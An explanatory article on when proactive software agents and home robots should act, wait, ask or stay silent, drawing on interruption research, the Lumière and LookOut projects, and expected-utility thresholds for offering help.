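# When helpful assistants and home robots should hold back, wait or keep out of the way

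## What does it mean for a helpful agent to hold back?

A proactive agent is software or a robot that can speak or act without anyone asking it to at that moment. A home robot, for example, might be carrying clean laundry to the linen cupboard in the living room. The door is half open, and two people inside are talking in low voices. Nobody has told the robot to come in or stay out. Putting the laundry away would take a minute, but the robot would have to pass between the two people. If it could go in but stays out, it is holding back, which means choosing not to act, speak or approach now. Psychologists, decision theorists and designers of robots and software have all studied when an agent should do that.

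The robot has more choices than going in or turning round. The table lists six choices, each with a rough equivalent for an assistant on a phone or computer.

| Option | The laundry robot | A software assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Stops in the hallway and drops the job | Finds a clumsy sentence in a letter and leaves it alone |
| Wait | Stays back until the conversation ends, then goes in | Keeps a reminder until a meeting is over |
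| Signal quietly | Sets the basket down where the two can see it | Puts a small mark on an icon |
| Ask | Says from the doorway, "May I come in?" | Sends a message that needs a yes or a no |
| Act | Walks in and fills the cupboard | Sends the email or changes the calendar |
| Withdraw | Goes back to the laundry room, out of sight and earshot | Closes its panel and stops listening |

For the first few minutes, a robot waiting for a conversation to end looks the same as one doing nothing. But the waiting robot still has a job to do, so it needs a way to tell when the conversation has ended. This is usually called deferral, which means keeping an offer or message for later instead of delivering it now or dropping it. Withdrawing is different from waiting because it means moving away, which matters when a robot disturbs people just by being nearby. For example, two people may change the subject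 if they notice a machine with a camera and a microphone outside the door.

Asking is often the considerate choice, but a question from the doorway also interrupts the conversation, since somebody has to stop, listen and answer. If the cupboard were just inside the door, a robot that slipped in silently might disturb the conversation less than one that asked permission. The robot can also combine options by leaving the basket in view, going away, and coming back after supper.

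### Whether, when and how noticeably

Choosing whether to hold back involves three decisions that designers easily confuse: whether people want the help, whether now is the right time for it, and how noticeably to offer it.

The two people may well want the laundry put away, and perhaps they set the robot going that morning, but this tells the robot very little about whether they want it in the room during a difficult conversation. A robot that treats their wish as permission to come in at any time will interrupt them, and one that treats "not now" as "never" will leave the basket in the hall all week. Help can also be unwanted when the moment is fine. The two may just be waiting for a kettle and wouldn't mind the robot coming in, but if one of them meant to iron the shirts first, putting the laundry away would be unwelcome whenever the robot did it.

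An agent also chooses how noticeably to offer help. It can make the same offer by leaving a basket by the door or by announcing it loudly. Timing matters more for the announcement, because people can ignore a basket at almost any moment. Delay can also change whether anyone wants the help. A towel is useful to someone stepping out of the shower, but not twenty minutes later.

Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an AI Act?*, make a similar distinction for software agents between the scene, which is what an observer can identify (the people, the objects, the room, the activity), and the context, which is what the situation means to the person in it. The same living room is "my home" to one person and somebody else's to another, and they will behave differently in it. The laundry robot's camera can establish that two people are sitting on a sofa, but not so easily that one is telling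 the other about a diagnosis. On this view, agents tend to fail more at understanding what a situation means to people than at sensing it, so a better camera would give only limited help.

Jung and colleagues also ask designers to match an offer to what the person is doing. Suggesting that someone rethink their long-term goals is disruptive when they are busy with a simple task. For example, a robot shouldn't suggest reorganizing the cupboard to someone looking for socks. Jung and colleagues treat timing as a separate question, and they want agents to vary the strength and form of an intervention, not just decide whether to intervene. They also want users to be able to defer, reject or change whatever the agent suggests. The proposal is conceptual, and they have not yet tested it on people or working systems.

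### Terms for weighing help against disturbance

Research on these decisions uses a few terms from statistics, economics and machine learning. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely something is. Given the low voices, the laundry robot might estimate a probability of 0.3 that the two people would welcome it.

Utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is. Expected utility is the sum of the utilities of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a welcome visit is worth 4 points, an unwelcome one −6, and staying out 0. If the robot estimates a 0.3 probability that it is welcome, the expected utility of going in is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 6 = −3, so it should stay in the hallway. If the two people were laughing at the television with the door wide open, the robot might raise its estimate to 0.8. The expected utility would then be 0.8 × 4 − 0.2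 × 6 = 2, and the robot should go in. The action threshold, the probability above which acting is better than doing nothing, is between those two estimates. The points here are invented, and much of the difficulty in practice is choosing them, because someone has to value an interrupted conversation on the same scale as a tidy cupboard.

The robot can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is giving help that isn't wanted, as when the robot enters a room and two people talking there fall silent until it leaves. A miss is failing to give help that is wanted, as when the robot stays outside while one of them, already late for work, looks for a clean shirt that is in the robot's basket. People tend to notice a false alarm at once but may never learn of a miss, so complaints are a poor guide to how often misses happen.

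Reward is the score a learning system receives for what it does, such as one point for every garment that reaches the cupboard. The objective is the quantity designers train or program an agent to maximise, such as the total of those points over a day. Under that objective, training would push the laundry robot towards walking in every time, because it loses no points for spoiling a conversation and gains none for waiting in the hallway.

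### Assistants that act unprompted in late 2026

Few homes have a robot that puts away the laundry, but software that acts unprompted became a mass-market product in autumn 2026. Meta announced its agent, Muse, on September 8. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), it is more proactive and runs for longer than a typical chatbot. OpenAI followed on September 29 with dots, which it describes in *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents". Muse was still at the top of the App Store in late October, Siegler noted in *Profoundly Proactive* (2026). On December 2, OpenAI extended dots from its more expensive plans to ChatGPT Plus.

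A dot, one of OpenAI's always-on agents, has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working between conversations. When its user is busy elsewhere, it looks through the apps the user has connected, using tools that can read but not change anything. OpenAI calls this proactive research, Reynar (2026) reported in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a television that the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less. The dot notices the new price and checks the store's price-match policy without being asked, but waits for the user's approval before starting a refund request. Dots can also start conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for October 28 announced a trial in which dots text some American subscribers updates that may be relevant.

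Muse works similarly. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises suggestions "unprompted", some of them based on details a person mentioned only once. Muse can turn a recipe video that someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list. It continues longer tasks after the user closes the app, and gets in touch again if there is news or if it needs their consent.

Both companies give users a fair amount of control. A dot's user decides what it may do on its own, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's help pages, lists an "Always ask" setting that makes the dot ask before opening each new website. OpenAI designed dots to ask before making a payment or a booking, and to hand over to the user for the most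 sensitive steps, such as changing a password or transferring money. Users can pause or delete a dot, and Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) describes an activity view where they can watch, stop or redirect its background tasks. Muse's users choose which apps it connects to and what it may do in them, such as whether it may only read their mail or also send it. Muse checks with them before it sends an email or buys anything, keeps a record of what it has done and plans to do, and can "forget" particular facts on request.

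Most of these controls determine what the agent may do, much more than when it may speak up. In the television example, the agent can't spend money without the user's consent, but its request for consent may come at a quiet moment or in the middle of dinner. Making fewer requests disturbs the user less but also gives them less control. Once a user has approved a login, Xcelcor explains, the dot stays signed in to that website until the session expires, so the user isn't asked at every visit. Researchers have begun to test whether the language models behind such assistants can tell when to stay silent.

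Early reviewers mostly liked the messages they got. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found the first requests for permission well paced and not annoying. Ortiz, who had been skeptical of agents, set up a dot, gave it no further input, and was amazed by the notifications it began to send. Siegler argues most fully for agents that speak first. He says that people who can ask an assistant for anything often can't think what to ask for, or try one idea and stop, and that an unprompted suggestion gets them going again. He adds that an assistant that makes too many suggestions will annoy people into turning it off. These are technology writers' impressions from the first weeks after a product's release, and they may not carry over to people who never sought out an agent.

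Selland (2026) describes an encounter of that second sort in *I've Heard the Future of Consumer AI and It Needs to Pipe Down*. He was exercising at a gym when Workout Buddy, a feature of Apple's fitness software, began to praise his progress in a cheerful voice through his earphones. He had apparently agreed to it by clicking through a screen while installing an update. Over his next few workouts he searched the menus on his phone for a way to stop it, and asking Siri only confused matters. The switch was in the Workout app on his watch, and he had to turn the feature off separately for each type of exercise.

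This is one man's account, but it shows that the three decisions are separate. Selland had at most agreed to the help in general, not to its timing or to a voice in his ears, which is about as noticeable as an offer can be. He thinks software should wait until someone calls it. That rule would end false alarms of this kind, but the software would then miss cases where users need something and don't think to ask, as with the cheaper television. OpenAI drew a milder conclusion when it retired Pulse, an earlier proactive feature of ChatGPT. It wrote in *ChatGPT Pulse* that unprompted help proved most useful when it was, among other things, "steerable by the user". A lack of such control explains much of Selland's annoyance, since he objected less to the feature's existence than to the trouble of making it stop.

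## What does an interruption cost the person interrupted?

Selland could keep exercising while the voice in his earphones talked. But many interruptions make a person stop one task, deal with another and then find their place in the first again. The cost of an interruption is the time lost, the errors and stress it causes, or the money the person would pay to avoid it. Psychologists have mostly measured time, errors and stress.

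Suppose someone is adding up household bills in their head when a robot asks where the towels go. They have to remember the running total and their place in the pile while they answer, then pick up the sum again. According to the memory-for-goals theory proposed by psychologists Altmann and Trafton, each goal in memory has a level of activation, and the most active goal guides what the person does. A goal's activation rises when the person uses it and otherwise fades. The goal of adding up the bills therefore weakens while the person thinks about towels, and afterwards they have to raise its activation above that of competing goals. A pencil tick beside the last bill would help, since without one they may add the same bill twice.

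Interruptions can make people lose their place in a task without making them worse at its individual steps. In an experiment reported in *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance* (Radović, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), students memorised five questions about a number on a screen, such as whether it was red or blue, or odd or even, and answered them in a fixed order. Occasionally they had to stop and sort ten letters into vowels and consonants. In the group with the fewest interruptions, students resumed at the wrong question 13.7% of the time, while people who weren't interrupted lost their place less than 1% of the time. Interruptions didn't make students any more likely to answer a question incorrectly, for example by calling a red number blue.

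### How long it takes to get back

Resumption lag is the time between the end of an interruption and the first action back on the original task. If the person picks up the next bill four seconds after the robot leaves with the towels, the lag is four seconds. Researchers like this measure partly because a computer can record it without asking people how they feel.

The lag doesn't include the time spent on the interruption itself, or any mistakes and irritation that follow. The person may also take the first action before fully remembering where they were, since picking up a bill is easier than remembering the total. If the person never goes back to the task, there is no lag to measure. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, describes an airline crew in Detroit whom an air traffic controller interrupted during their preflight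 checklist. They didn't resume the checklist, took off with the flaps wrongly set, and crashed.

People take much longer to resume work after an interruption in real workplaces than in laboratory experiments. The review *Interruption science as a research field* cites studies in which people took up to 25 minutes to return to interrupted activities and never resumed about a quarter of them. Estimates of the working time lost to interruptions range from 5% to 28%. According to *Work interruptions of office workers*, people often move through several other distractions before returning to their main task, and recovering from an email typically takes several minutes. Experimenters usually tell participants to go straight back to work, so laboratory lags of a few seconds measure little beyond the mental effort of returning.

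### Why the end of a step is a better moment

In 1986 Miyata and Norman suggested that the best time to interrupt someone is at a task boundary, when they have finished one task and not yet started the next. The person's mental load should drop briefly then, so they have less to hold in memory and less to rebuild afterward.

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, tested the effects of interruptions on 50 people doing short jobs such as adding four-digit numbers, counting words and filling in forms. The interruptions were news summaries and decisions about shares, each lasting about 20 seconds. Half the people got them midway through a job, and the other half got the same ones between jobs. Excluding the time spent on the interruption, jobs interrupted midway took longer than uninterrupted ones, by 3% for forms and 27% for counting. Interruptions between jobs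 caused no delay. People interrupted midway also found the interruptions 31% to 106% more annoying, depending on the job, than those interrupted between jobs, and their anxiety rose about twice as much over the session.

They also made about twice as many errors, roughly two in every ten jobs instead of one. But they made no more errors in the interrupted jobs than in the others. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people who expect an interruption set aside some attention for it, and so do everything a little worse. If so, an assistant that often interrupts may cause mistakes even in jobs it doesn't interrupt.

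Two smaller experiments compared moments within a single task. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey interrupted 16 people as they edited documents, summarised videos and searched the web. Annoyance was 56% higher at the worst moments, such as halfway through typing a correction, than at the best, such as just after finishing one. Interruptions at random moments were 43% more annoying than those at the best moments, but with so few people that difference wasn't statistically reliable. They also found no effect on how long people took to resume the task, perhaps because their software recorded times only to the nearest second.

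In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, Iqbal and Bailey (2005) found that the timing of an interruption affected how quickly people resumed their task. They used pupil size, which increases with mental effort, to identify the easiest and hardest boundaries between steps in each task. Their 12 participants took 2.1 seconds to resume after an interruption at the easiest boundaries, 5.7 seconds after an interruption at a random moment, and 6.7 seconds after one at the hardest boundaries. The good and bad moments were only a few seconds apart on average, so a system wouldn't have to hold a message for long to deliver it at a better time.

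Iqbal and Bailey later summarized this work as showing that random interruptions make people take up to 30% longer to resume, with up to twice the errors and twice the bad feeling. The error and annoyance figures match Bailey and Konstan's. The 30% probably comes from their 27%, but that was the extra time people took to complete a task interrupted midway, not to resume one interrupted at random. The 2005 experiment measured resumption directly and found a much bigger difference. Bailey worked on all of these studies, so they are not independent, but they all found that timing affects how people feel.

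### Predicting which boundaries are cheap

Few assistants can measure their users' pupils. Iqbal and Bailey, in *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption* (2006), asked whether a task's structure could instead identify the boundaries where interruptions are less disruptive. Twelve people edited short videos, planned routes and corrected documents. For each kind of task, Iqbal and Bailey drew up a hierarchy of steps and substeps and chose ten boundaries within it. An experimenter watched each person's screen from another computer and, at a chosen boundary, sent a share-trading question that covered their work on the screen. Everyone did five tasks of each kind and was interrupted twice in each, which gave 360 resumption lags. They kept 337 after removing outliers and errors.

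They tried seven features of a boundary as predictors, including how much of the task was finished and whether the screen showed an obvious cue for what to do next. Three survived:

- **Level:** how far down the hierarchy the boundary lies. The gap between editing a video and saving it is at level 1, and gaps between smaller steps have higher numbers.
- **Carryover:** how much the person must remember across the boundary, from 0 for nothing to 3 for something like a seven-digit number.
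- **Difficulty of the next step:** from 1 for moving the mouse to 6 for mental arithmetic.

With the lag in milliseconds, the fitted equation is

ln(lag) = 6.197 + 0.380 × level + 0.158 × carryover + 0.077 × difficulty

Because the equation uses the logarithm of the lag, each predictor multiplies the lag. The lag grows by about 46% for each level further down, 17% for each extra point of carryover and 8% for each extra point of difficulty. The equation predicts a lag of about 0.8 seconds between editing a video and saving it (level 1, carryover 0, difficulty 1). It predicts 3.9 seconds for a boundary at level 3 where someone has to carry a seven-digit number into a sum.

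The three predictors explained 26% of the variance in the logarithm of the lag, so most of the variation had other causes. Iqbal and Bailey therefore stopped trying to predict exact times and sorted the lags into low, medium and high cost. A small neural network that used the same three predictors put 63% of them in the right class. Random guessing would have scored 33%, and always answering "medium" would have scored 53%.

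They then tried the network on 12 new people doing new tasks, making collages and designing electronic forms. It was right 53% of the time, and it had predicted low disruption for five of the 24 interruptions that proved highly disruptive. Even so, the typical lag was 0.46 seconds where it predicted low disruption, 1.01 seconds for medium and 1.70 seconds for high. A rough guide to task structure therefore seems better than none, at least for tasks with a fairly fixed order. But someone has to write out the hierarchy for every task in advance, which is feasible for a standard form but much harder for an evening at home. Later systems have tried to judge a person's state from sensors instead.

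### Working faster under more stress

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that people finished work faster when they were interrupted. They had 48 people, mostly German university students, play a personnel manager who has come back from holiday to a full inbox. Each person answered three batches of 12 emails. During two of the batches, someone playing their supervisor telephoned or messaged them about every two minutes, either about personnel matters or about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

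Excluding the time spent dealing with the supervisor, a batch of emails took 22.8 minutes without interruptions, 20.3 minutes with related ones and 20.6 minutes with unrelated ones. The interrupted emails were slightly shorter, but had no more errors and were just as polite. However, people's average stress rating rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale when they were interrupted, and they also reported more frustration, time pressure and effort. Questions on the same topic as the emails were just as disruptive as the ones about hot dogs, although office workers in an earlier field study had said that same-topic interruptions helped them.

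Mark and colleagues suggest that people who know they will lose time to interruptions work faster and write less to make up for it. Each interruption might still cause a resumption lag that the faster pace hides. They did not measure working speed just after an interruption, but a hidden lag is plausible. Ten interruptions at 6.7 seconds each, the longest average lag in Iqbal and Bailey's 2005 experiment, would add just over a minute, and the interrupted emails took over two minutes less than the uninterrupted ones. Anyone who measured only the total time would miss the stress and conclude that interruptions do no harm.

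People don't always speed up, however. Radović and colleagues compared students interrupted 24 times with students interrupted 214 times. The second group resumed faster, in 1.7 seconds instead of 2.3, and lost their place less often. But they took 1.46 seconds over each uninterrupted step, compared with 1.05 seconds in the first group. Radović and colleagues think that people who expect interruptions prepare for them, which helps them resume but slows them down when no interruption comes. Only the email writers got faster, perhaps because they could save time by leaving out sentences, while these students had to answer every question.

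The inbox experiment was also too short to show whether people would get used to the interruptions or feel steadily worse. Mark and colleagues saw the extra stress after only about 20 minutes of interrupted work.

### When warnings stop working

Hospitals give some idea of how repeated interruptions affect people over months and years. Prescribing software shows doctors a warning when, for example, two drugs may interact badly. Many of these warnings are irrelevant to the patient, and doctors who see too many may develop "alert fatigue" and begin to dismiss even important ones without much thought.

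*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction warnings. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the warnings on average, with rates in individual studies from 55.4% to 95.7%. Overriding a warning is often the right decision. Pharmaceutical Press describes an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts in ten months were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90% of the alerts, and the researchers agreed with them in most cases. Mistaken overrides are more worrying, and the review found estimates of their share of all overrides from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

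A high override rate doesn't prove that anyone is fatigued, either. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that included a way to tell whether alert fatigue was present. They discuss a study in which clinicians wrongly dismissed drug-interaction warnings more often than other kinds, but did not dismiss them most often overall. Tired clinicians would probably dismiss every kind at a similar rate, so these clinicians may instead have underestimated how serious the interactions were. If so, clearer wording might help more than reducing the number of warnings. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from a baseline.

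That measure would suit a home assistant too. Suppose a person reads nearly all of its useful messages in the first month but only half of them in the sixth. Each unnecessary message may have taken only a few seconds, but after many of them the person has learned to ignore the assistant and may miss a message that matters. Resumption lag would not measure this effect.

### What people gain from being interrupted

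Most interruptions in these experiments, such as those involving fictional share prices, were useless to the people who received them, so the experiments measured the harm of interruptions with almost none of the benefit. In real life, an assistant may interrupt to tell someone that the bath is overflowing, or to ask a question that saves an hour of work on the wrong thing.

Some interruptions may help with the work itself. McFarlane cites research by Speier, Valacich and Vessey in which people did better on simple tasks when interrupted but worse on complex ones. Mark and colleagues also mention a field study of managers that reported possible benefits.

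Pauses can also be restful. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined experiments on very short breaks between work tasks. People who took them had more energy and less fatigue, both by a small margin of about a third of a standard deviation. A break between tasks is very different from a demand in the middle of one, so this finding better supports leaving people's pauses alone than filling them with suggestions.

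### Four ways to arrange an interruption

McFarlane distinguishes four ways a system can interrupt a person. An immediate interruption takes over at once. In a negotiated one, the system announces that it has something to communicate, and the person decides whether and when to deal with it. In a mediated one, a go-between, such as a piece of software, chooses the moment. A scheduled interruption comes at a time fixed in advance. Mediated and scheduled interruptions both use deferral.

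McFarlane compared four ways of interrupting people by having 36 participants play a deliberately hectic video game. Players moved a stretcher to catch diplomats jumping from a building, and each diplomat had to bounce three times to reach safety. Every few seconds a second task came up, in which the player matched shapes or colours. This task hid the game, which kept running.

| Method | What happened in the game | Did well on | Did badly on |
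|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The matching task replaced the game at once | Prompt and complete matching | Matching errors, wrong key presses |
| Negotiated | The matching task flashed briefly and the player chose when to open it | Diplomats saved, players' preference | Matches done late or not at all |
| Mediated | Software usually held matching tasks back while several diplomats were in the air | Complete matching, players' preference | Predictability |
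| Scheduled | The game switched to any waiting matching tasks every 25 seconds | Few switches between tasks | Diplomats saved, prompt matching |

McFarlane concluded that negotiation was best overall, but that immediate interruption was best when a small delay in handling the interruption matters a great deal. This suggests that an assistant should put a mark on an icon for most messages and make a loud announcement for a gas leak. Negotiation still takes effort, since the person has to notice the signal, decide what to do about it and remember that something is waiting.

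Negotiation was the first choice of 17 of the 36 players, but nine ranked it third or last. Players also tended to do best with the method they liked best on several measures, including the number of diplomats saved. But what they had said beforehand about their skill at handling interruptions did not predict how well they did. An assistant might therefore learn more by letting someone try several settings than by asking how easily they get distracted.

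The mediated version only counted the diplomats on the screen, and a better go-between might have got better results. *A framework for context-sensitive coordination of human interruptions in human-computer interaction*, a later project, found that mediation based on more information about the situation significantly shortened the time people took to resume their main task. But users also have to supervise a go-between, since they need to trust that it isn't holding back a message they need. McFarlane's game couldn't be paused, which makes it more like air traffic control than writing a letter, and McFarlane offered the resulting guidelines as tentative.

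## When is doing nothing the better choice?

In the 1990s, the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated in public whether software should ever act unasked. Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, favoured "direct manipulation", his term for programs in which people point at visible objects, see the result at once and can undo it. Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, was building software agents, which learn a person's interests and act for them without waiting for a command.

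In the debates excerpted in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), Maes argued that the web had grown too large and changeable for anyone to keep track of, so people would have to delegate, as they do when a mechanic fixes their car. Letizia, an agent from her laboratory, looked ahead through the links on a web page and pointed out anything that matched the user's interests. Shneiderman answered that people want to predict what a program will do and to feel responsible for the result. In his statement for *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), he also doubted that a computer could easily work out what its user intends.

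Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Someone else used it during the debate, and almost all the pictures were blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman found this funny but thought it made a serious point about agents that don't do what people expect.

Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than the title suggests. Maes called the two approaches complementary and imagined an agent that highlighted promising films inside a film browser Shneiderman had designed. But such an agent still needs a way to decide when a suggestion is worth making.

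### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Researchers at Microsoft had been working on this problem since 1993 in a project called Lumière. They began by testing whether people could give useful advice by watching someone work, as Horvitz, Breese and colleagues describe in *The Lumière Project* (1998). Experts in a separate room watched a copy of a spreadsheet user's screen and typed advice, which the user believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were usually unsure, and bad advice did harm because users took it seriously and began trying out features they didn't need. The experts saw this, concluded that they had guessed right, and sent more advice of the same kind. With practice they became more reluctant to offer advice, and began it with phrases such as "if you are trying to do x".

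The team then built a prototype for Excel that estimated the probability that the user wanted help. Its evidence included sudden pauses, searches through several menus and commands that the user quickly undid. These signs are ambiguous, since someone may pause because the phone rings, for example. When the probability passed a threshold, a small window offered help. The user could change the threshold with a slider that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more". If the user ignored the window, it closed with a brief apology, and the offer didn't come back until the program's estimate of the most likely problem changed.

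The Office Assistant, the animated paperclip that Microsoft shipped with Office 97, grew out of this work but left out most of the restraint. According to Horvitz and colleagues, it decided when to step in without using the probability that someone wanted help or the expected utility of offering it. The project's probabilistic models ran only when the user asked for help. Separate, fairly simple rules triggered unrequested tips, and Horvitz recalls in *Lumiere Project* that the researchers had worried these would distract people. Microsoft (2001) turned the assistant off by default in its next version of Office, explaining that the software was now so easy to use that nobody needed it.

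The paperclip didn't weigh the value of its help against the disturbance it caused, so its unpopularity is poor evidence against doing so. People had complaints besides its bad timing. In a Stanford thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Swartz found that reactions to such an assistant also depended on how it looked, what it was called and whether it followed ordinary social etiquette.

### How LookOut chose

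Eric Horvitz, who led much of the Lumière work, proposed a middle way between agents and direct manipulation in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the system may start the next step. Horvitz lists twelve design principles, and more than half concern restraint. An agent should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting, allowing for the chance that it is wrong about what the user wants. It should consider waiting until the user is less busy, and ask a question only when the answer is worth the interruption. Users need a quick way to start or stop the service. Wrong guesses should disrupt them as little as possible, so an unwanted offer should be easy to refuse and should disappear by itself. An agent that is unsure of the details should do less, but do it correctly. It should also be as polite as people expect a considerate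 assistant to be.

Horvitz tried these principles out in LookOut, a calendar helper for Microsoft's email program, Outlook. Each time the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or make an appointment. The researchers had trained it on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked whether the user wanted help if it was middling, and opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment if it was high. If the email gave no definite day, LookOut showed the whole week instead of guessing.

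In one setting, an animated character asked its question aloud and listened for the answer. If the user said "not now" or "go away", the character nodded and disappeared. If the user said nothing, it waited, made an apologetic gesture and left. The length of the wait depended on the estimated probability, and LookOut extended it if it heard a "hmmm". A quieter setting put a red check mark on a small icon whenever LookOut would otherwise have stepped in. Across its settings, LookOut had versions of all six options that the laundry robot had in the hallway.

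### The probability at which acting becomes worthwhile

The rule behind these choices compares four outcomes. A means the agent acts and ¬A means it does nothing. G means the user has the goal that the agent could help with and ¬G means they don't. The utility of each combination is u. The numbers here are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | The user wants the help (G) | The user doesn't (¬G) |
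|---|---|---|
| Act (A) | u(A,G) = 1 | u(A,¬G) = 0.2 |
| Do nothing (¬A) | u(¬A,G) = 0.4 | u(¬A,¬G) = 0.9 |

If p is the probability of G, the expected utilities are

EU(A) = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

EU(¬A) = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

The two are equal at the action threshold, p\*. Collecting terms gives

p\* × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p\*) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The bracket on the left is the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse it is to do nothing than to act when the user wants help. The bracket on the right is the cost of a false alarm. Solving for p\* gives

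p\* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])

The threshold p\* is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. With the numbers in the table, the loss is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 for a false alarm and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for a miss, so p\* = 0.7 / 1.3, or about 0.54. The agent should do nothing when the probability is below p\*.

The threshold p\* depends only on how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. If they are equally bad, p\* is 0.5, and if a false alarm is nine times as bad, p\* is 0.9. For the laundry robot, a false alarm lost 6 points and a miss lost 4, so its threshold was 0.6.

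The threshold also depends on the situation. If the user is concentrating hard, the value of unwanted help might fall from 0.2 to 0. The loss from a false alarm would then rise to 0.9, and p\* would rise to 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.60. Horvitz points out that being in a hurry can lower the threshold, because it makes a miss worse. If u(¬A,G) falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and the other values stay as in the table, p\* falls to about 0.44.

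Help that the user wants may also be worth less when they are concentrating, because it still interrupts them. If u(A,G) falls to 0.8 when unwanted help is worth 0, the threshold rises further, to 0.69. LookOut's single probability covers only whether someone has a use for the calendar, so timing has to be handled through the utilities or a separate delay. *PRISM* (2026), a recent version of the rule for language-model agents, instead estimates both the probability that the person needs help and the probability that they will accept it.

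### When to ask instead

A third option is to ask the user, which Horvitz calls dialog (D). A question usually does less harm than unwanted action but is less convenient than having the job already done. Suppose asking has a utility of 0.85 when the user wants the help and 0.7 when they don't, with the other values as in the table.

The formula for p\* works for any two options, so it now gives two thresholds. Between doing nothing and asking, the losses from choosing wrongly are 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and 0.85 − 0.4 = 0.45, so the threshold is 0.2 / 0.65, or about 0.31. Between asking and acting, the losses are 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and 1 − 0.85 = 0.15, so the threshold is 0.5 / 0.65, or about 0.77. The agent should do nothing below 0.31, ask between 0.31 and 0.77, and act above 0.77.

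| Probability that the user wants help | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **0.80** | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | **0.78** | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.84 | **0.92** |

The old threshold of 0.54 no longer matters, because at that probability asking is better than either acting or doing nothing. Adding the option to ask a question with little downside therefore makes the agent act on its own less often, but also makes it ask in some cases where it would otherwise have stayed silent. At a probability of 0.4, for example, the agent should ask if it can and otherwise do nothing.

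Questions can sometimes burden the user, though. If asking were worth only 0.7 when the user wants help and 0.5 when they don't, it would never be the best option, however likely the user was to want help, and the agent would again have to choose between acting and doing nothing. Questions may well be this disruptive for someone whose hands are full or who is in the middle of a difficult conversation.

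### Waiting for a cheaper moment

An agent's decision not to offer help may be right only for the moment, because the threshold for offering can change with what the person is doing. Suppose the probability that someone wants help is 0.57. That is below the threshold of 0.60 while they are concentrating, but above the threshold of 0.54 once they stop. An agent that treats its first decision as final will miss a worthwhile offer a few minutes later.

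An agent should wait if the expected benefit of a better moment is larger than the expected loss from delay. Suppose interrupting has a penalty of 10 points now and 2 points at a quiet moment. There is a 0.7 chance of a quiet moment within five minutes, and if none comes the agent will interrupt anyway. Delay reduces the message's value by 3 points on average. The expected loss is 10 points for interrupting now and 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 3 = 7.4 points for waiting, so the agent should wait. Waiting reduces the interruption penalty by 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 points on average, so the agent should send a message at once if delay would reduce its value by more than that.

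People also find many things out for themselves. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) therefore compares alerting a user to an email with letting them find it when they next check their inbox. The value of the alert is the rate at which the message loses value multiplied by the time until the user would have seen it anyway. The system should send the alert only if that value exceeds the expected cost of the interruption.

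For example, an email might lose 2 cents of value a minute, and its recipient might be due to check their mail in half an hour, so an alert now would save 60 cents. If there is a 0.6 chance that they are writing something difficult, when an interruption costs them a dollar, and a 0.4 chance that they are idly browsing, when it costs 10 cents, the expected cost is 64 cents and the system should stay quiet. If the email loses 3 cents a minute, the system should send the alert, because it would save 90 cents. Two of the less urgent emails might also justify an interruption together, since one alert about both could save $1.20 and might cost only a little more than 64 cents. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding values this way can overstate the benefit, because emails that arrive in quick succession are often about the same thing.

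Even help that someone wants can come a few seconds too early. LookOut's designers recorded how long several users spent on each message before opening the calendar themselves. People spent longer on longer messages, following an S-shaped curve that levelled off once messages were fairly long. In the sample Horvitz plots for one user, the times run up to about ten seconds. LookOut used a default delay based on these studies, and could also learn a particular user's timing by watching them. These times show when people start a task on their own, which may be later than when they would have welcomed an offer.

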